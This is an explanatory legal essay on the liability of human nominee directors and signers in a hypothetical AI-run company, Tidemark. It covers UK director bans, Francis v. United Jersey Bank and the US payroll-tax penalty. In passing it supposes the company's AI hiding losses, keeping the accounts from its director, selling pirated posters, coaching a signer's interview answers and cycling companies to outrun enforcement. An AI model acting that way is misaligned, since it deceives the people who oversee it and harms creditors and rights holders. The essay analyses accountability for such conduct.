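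All of this could happen at Tidemark. An AI that both places the orders and keeps the books has Leeson's double role, and could hide a loss deliberately or by repeating its own mistake. A careful director would get the bank statements directly from the bank and have someone else compare them with the AI's figures. She would also want an explanation if a poster shop suddenly became very profitable, or if the AI kept asking its owner for cash.

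According to the Zurich study, courts expect more of highly paid directors, so Sam's £500 a year would count in his favour but would not excuse him completely. In the judgment, as quoted in the case summary *In Re Barings Plc*, the judge promised to recognise incompetence "from the chairman of the board down to the most junior director". The judge also refused to let directors argue that they could have done an easier job competently.

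Neither case requires a director to check every decision. *Company Directors Disqualification Act*, a guide by the insolvency firm Purnells, cites another case for the rule that a director can't leave everything to others and must see that "an apparently proper management system" is in place. Under that rule, if Dana sets a spending limit for the AI, keeps independent records and reviews them every month, she probably has a good answer to a charge of neglect even if the AI makes a bad purchase between reviews.

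A director who did not know about wrongdoing can still be criticised for failing to follow up a warning. The law firm CMS's *Delegation or abdication?* describes a director, Mr North, who did not know that colleagues were abusing the company's cheques. The judge criticised him because, when someone reported the abuse, he let the matter drop after a short meeting with the directors likely to be involved. Sam would make much the same mistake if the photographer complained about pirated artwork and he only asked the AI whether the complaint was true and relied on its answer.

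The recent case closest to Sam's is Neville Taylor's. According to the UK government's announcement, *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies*, a firm called Atherton Corporate paid him more than £250,000 to become the sole director of those companies. An earlier English case, Official Receiver v Vass, concerned a nominee director of more than a thousand companies.

The case against Taylor concerned 12 companies that had stopped trading. He had made little or no attempt to check their affairs or secure their records, and more than £7.6 million of their assets could not be traced. His nine-year ban was as long as the one Griffiths received for taking the money himself. Taylor had sold the use of his name for many companies to a scheme that undermined the insolvency system, which explains why he fared so much worse than Conway and Wassell. Someone who signed for a hundred AI-run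 companies would resemble Taylor more than Conway or Wassell.

### The figurehead defence in New Jersey

A ban protects future creditors but does not compensate past ones. In the United States, the estate of a passive director, Lillian Pritchard, had to pay more than $10 million. She sat on the board of her family's reinsurance brokerage, which passed money between insurers. Her sons took millions from it and recorded the payments as "loans". She resigned the day before the brokerage filed for bankruptcy in December 1975, and died before the trial.

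In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1978), the Superior Court of New Jersey accepted that a company director had not known what her sons were doing. But the company's annual statements were only three or four pages long, and a glance at the one for January 1970 would have shown that each son had taken more than $200,000 he was not entitled to. By January 1975, the company's short-term debts exceeded its short-term assets by more than $10 million. Her lawyers called her a mere figurehead. The judge replied that in law "there is no such thing as a 'figurehead' director" and held that a director must at least ask for the annual statements, read them and react to them.

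The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981). It also noted that one son had ordered the statements delivered only to him, so she would have had to insist on seeing them. Software that controlled a company's email could keep the accounts from Sam even more easily, but on this reasoning he ought to ask for them and treat a refusal as a warning.

Kesten and Kraakman (2009), in *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, read the case as restating the traditional American view that every director has a minimum duty of attentiveness. Their subtitle, "When a Good Story Makes Bad Law", suggests that they had reservations about the case as a precedent.

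The rule's limits matter for an AI-run company. Pritchard was liable because careful reading would have exposed the theft and an objection would probably have stopped it. The trial judge distinguished an earlier case in which a passive owner had escaped liability for a single transaction that looked legitimate. Tidemark's annual accounts would show an AI draining the bank account, but they would record sales of pirated posters as ordinary sales. Sam could also argue that the AI would have ignored his objection, or that its owner would have replaced him. The plaintiff would reply that Sam could have gone to the bank or the police.

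Delaware gives directors more protection. A corporation's certificate can excuse them from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director who makes no attempt to supervise might still be acting in bad faith. An LLC's operating agreement can go further and eliminate a manager's fiduciary duties, leaving only a basic contractual duty of good faith and fair dealing. If Sam managed Tidemark LLC under such an agreement, a claim like the one against Pritchard's estate would have very little legal basis.

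### The penalty for unpaid payroll tax

No operating agreement can waive federal tax law. An American employer withholds income tax and the employee's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes from wages, and owes that money to the government. Miller and Petersen (2008), two IRS lawyers, explain in *IRC § 6672* that employees get credit for the withheld tax even if the employer never hands it over, so the government loses the money if the employer has disappeared.

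If a business does not pay over the tax it has withheld, section 6672 of the Internal Revenue Code lets the IRS recover it from the people responsible for paying it. The penalty equals the full unpaid amount. If several people are liable, each owes that amount, although the IRS may collect it only once.

To be liable, someone must be a "responsible person", which is different from the "responsible party" on the EIN application. The IRS's *5.7.3 Establishing Responsibility and Willfulness for the Trust Fund Recovery Penalty (TFRP)* (2025), a manual for its collection staff, describes a responsible person as someone with the duty to see that the taxes are paid and the authority to decide which creditors get money. The person must also have acted wilfully. Knowing about the debt and paying other bills first is enough, as is plain indifference to whether the company pays its taxes, and no bad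 motive is required.

The name on Form SS-4 does not settle either point. The manual tells staff to find out who hires and fires, controls the payroll, signs the tax returns and chooses which bills to pay. It does not list the EIN application among these signs, and it says that being an officer or shareholder can't be the sole basis for liability. The application could still be useful evidence, since anyone who told the IRS that they controlled the company's money would find it awkward to deny this later. But the IRS would need to show who had control when the taxes went unpaid, which might be years after the company got its EIN.

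Courts have ruled against people who had real authority but did not use it. Christopher Lyon, a recent college graduate, was president and sole director of a coal company that his father actually ran. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *What Constitutes a Responsible Person?* (2004), he said he signed papers where he was told, without reading them. The IRS sought more than $338,000. A federal appeals court ruled against him because he held "all the legal cards" and could have paid the taxes, even if doing so might have got him fired.

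Mary Johnson was the sole owner of Koba Institute, a government contractor, but she left her husband to run it and visited the office about once a month. As The Tax Adviser's *Delegating Authority Does Not Allow Taxpayer to Avoid Responsible Person Status* (2014) explains, the same court held her responsible because she had the power to control the company's finances, whether or not she used it. The court also found that she had acted wilfully, because she kept drawing her salary and letting Koba pay other creditors after the IRS told her about the debt. Dana would be in much the same position if she owned Tidemark and left its payroll to the AI.

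People who had no real power have fared better in court. The Tax Court excused a Mrs Fitzpatrick because she made no financial decisions for the company, according to The Tax Adviser's *Check signer not responsible person*. Tax Notes' *General Manager of Auto Shop Not Responsible for Tax Payments* reports that a court also cleared the manager of a Pennsylvania car repair shop after a two-day trial in 2023.

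The IRS manual's example of an innocent signer is a bookkeeper, which is Sam's job. The bookkeeper pays the bills that the treasurer gives her, and asks him which to pay when money is short. But the example depends on the treasurer, because the manual describes such work as taking place "under the supervision of someone else", and it is doubtful that an AI counts as someone. If Sam were also the sole director, with no human above him, the IRS could argue that he held all the legal power, as Lyon did.

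Some cases are very close. Joseph Warnement acted as chief executive of a struggling software company from 2012 but put off formally accepting the title until 2016, partly to avoid liability. The government claimed $609,681 from him. He could not sign cheques, and gave evidence that he needed the board's approval to spend money. Parker Tax Publishing's *CEO Calls into Question His Status as a Responsible Person* (2025) reports that the Court of Federal Claims left the question of his responsibility for trial because he had raised enough doubt "by the barest of margins". The court also ruled that if he was responsible, he had acted wilfully, because he knew about the taxes.

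The table applies both sets of rules to Tidemark, assuming it is a British company for the first and an American one for the second.

| Position at Tidemark | Has this person neglected a director's duty? | Liable for unpaid payroll tax? |
|---|---|---|
| Sole director who signs unread papers but could use the bank account | Yes | Probably, if they knew of the debt or were indifferent to it |
| Director who needs the owner's approval for every payment | Yes, if they never ask questions | Perhaps not |
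| Bookkeeper who isn't a director and pays the bills the owner chooses | No such duty | Generally no |
| Owner who isn't a director and leaves everything to the AI | Not merely as owner | Probably, if they could still direct the money and knew of the debt or were indifferent to it |
| Director of a company whose money only the AI can move | Probably, for allowing it | Doubtful |

Excusing people who had no power is fair, because nobody should owe $600,000 for typing cheques. But it also means a founder can protect a hired signer by giving the signer no control over the money, which makes Sam safer and Tidemark less accountable. Directors' duties have the opposite effect, because a director who wants to be safe must find out what is going on or resign.

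Congress generally exempts honorary volunteers on a charity's board from liability for its unpaid tax if they take no part in its finances and don't know the tax is unpaid, unless the exemption would leave no responsible person to pay it. A similar rule for ordinary companies would stop the founder of an AI-controlled company from making every human in it powerless, although it might also make a blameless person liable.

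Section 6672 covers only withheld taxes and some taxes that a business collects from its customers, such as the tax on air travel. If Tidemark's AI uses freelancers for all the work, the company may never withhold any tax, and then neither Dana nor Sam would risk this penalty.

### Could an AI be a shadow director?

British law also lets authorities pursue people who run a company without holding office. A de facto director acts as a director without a formal appointment, as Griffiths did for about nine years before Westmid appointed him. A shadow director gives directions or instructions that the directors are "accustomed to act" on. Shadow directors can owe directors' duties and face bans.

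An AI whose instructions Sam follows every day fits this description, except that it isn't legally a person. The definition was meant to expose whoever is really in charge, but here Sam would be the only person left.

The AI's developer is an unlikely candidate. A firm that sells the same model to thousands of customers may not know that Tidemark exists, and it gives Tidemark's board no instructions of its own. *Kids Company and the delegation of authority*, a note by the law firm Birketts on a failed British charity, quotes a judge's distinction between advising on a decision, even with real influence, and "actually participating in making a decision as a director". The judge was discussing de facto directors, but the distinction would help most software suppliers. A developer that chose Tidemark's strategy and sent Sam the resolutions to sign would face a greater legal risk.

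The AI's operator is the most promising candidate for a shadow director. If Dana writes the AI's goals, revises them every week and expects Sam to do as it says, her instructions reach him through the software much as they might through a secretary. It is harder to call her a shadow director if she told the AI two years ago to make money and has ignored it since. A judge could treat everything the AI has told Sam as her instruction, but "accustomed to act" suggests a continuing relationship between the board and a person, which she no longer has.

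A company can be a shadow director too. If Harbour Ltd ran the AI and sent Sam the AI's decisions, Harbour might qualify, but the photographer would then be suing another company and have to look for the humans behind it.

These cases depend on evidence of what people did. In a 2006 judgment published by The National Archives, the government sought bans against John Aviss and William Berry as directors of three failed companies that were short of nearly £19.5 million. Aviss accepted that the records had listed him as a director of one of the companies for 19 months, but said he had not realised it. An AI's logs could make such disputes easier to settle if someone had kept them.

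### What a signer stands to lose

The Court of Appeal said in Westmid that a ban should deter other directors, and compared choosing its length to criminal sentencing. Whether bans deter nominees depends on how often courts ban them, which is hard to establish. Courts ban nominees for unfitness, like any other director, so the total number of bans doesn't show how many went to people who only signed.

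The sums in Taylor's case are discouraging because a ban ends a nominee's future income but does not by itself take back past fees. He received roughly £600 per company, and the misconduct described in the announcement concerned 12 of more than 400 companies.

Sam earns £500 a year from one company, so a nine-year ban would cost him £4,500 in fees. If he thought there was a 1% chance of a ban each year, his expected loss would be £45, less than a tenth of his fee. The chance would have to exceed about 11% before the expected loss from a ban was greater than his fee. He might also worry about his reputation or a claim for damages, but fines as small as those in the first identity-verification cases would not change the calculation much.

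The timing weakens deterrence further. The provision that the courts used in Westmid and Barings originally applied only to companies that had become insolvent, though Parliament has since extended it to companies that dissolve without going through insolvency. Other grounds for a ban exist, but a solvent Tidemark could sell pirated posters for a long time without this one applying.

Cases are also slow enough that an AI could open and close many companies before one ends. Conway and Wassell received their bans more than five years after Westmid failed. *The Secretary of State for Business and Trade v Alexander David Greensill* (The National Archives, 2026) concerns the financier whose lending business collapsed in 2021. The government began proceedings in March 2024, and the court listed the trial for June 2026.

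A signer may also be too poor to pay the penalty. TaxConnections' *Recommending Assertion of Penalty*, a practitioner's guide to section 6672, says an IRS officer can decide not to pursue someone who couldn't pay. Its author has found that the IRS is less likely to let richer clients go. This is sensible debt collection, but it gives a founder who wants nobody to pay the penalty a reason to choose a poor signer.

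Signers who live abroad are even harder to reach. A British ban would stop a foreign nominee from directing British companies, but a creditor who won damages in London might need a court in the nominee's home country to enforce the award. In the United States, the IRS's *5.7.4 Investigation and Recommendation of the TFRP* (2025) allows staff to drop a case if the business has closed and they can't identify or find a responsible person.

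### What investigators gain from a late case

Defenders of human-only rules can concede most of this and still argue that the signer is useful. Even if Sam pays nothing, he can tell investigators who hired him, where the instructions came from and which bank holds the money. If an AI-run company had no human in it, investigators would have only its records, assuming they could get them.

When payroll tax goes unpaid, for example, an IRS officer tries to interview everyone who might be responsible and can summon anyone who won't attend. Staff must complete the interview form in person or by telephone, and may not send it to the person beforehand. That makes it harder for an AI to write Sam's answers for him, though the AI could still coach him. The officer also explains to Sam that he could be personally liable and how to avoid it. After that conversation, Sam could hardly claim that he didn't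 know about the debt.

Mary Johnson's case suggests that such a warning can work. When the IRS notified her that Koba had not paid its payroll taxes, she fired the finance director, told her husband to handle future payments personally and demanded proof of each one. From then on, Koba paid its taxes in full and generally on time, although it left the old debt unpaid. She had been almost as remote from the business as Dana is from Tidemark, but people followed her instructions because she owned it and could sign its cheques.

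Sam could do something similar only if he had comparable power. As sole director he could tell the bank to stop payments, or ask a court to wind the company up if it couldn't pay its debts. If the AI's owner could dismiss him that afternoon, he might only be able to warn the authorities.

Banning a signer can disrupt companies even when the signer has no power over them. Taylor had to leave at least 196 companies. If an AI ran those companies, it would have to find new people willing to sign, and they could read about Taylor's ban before agreeing.
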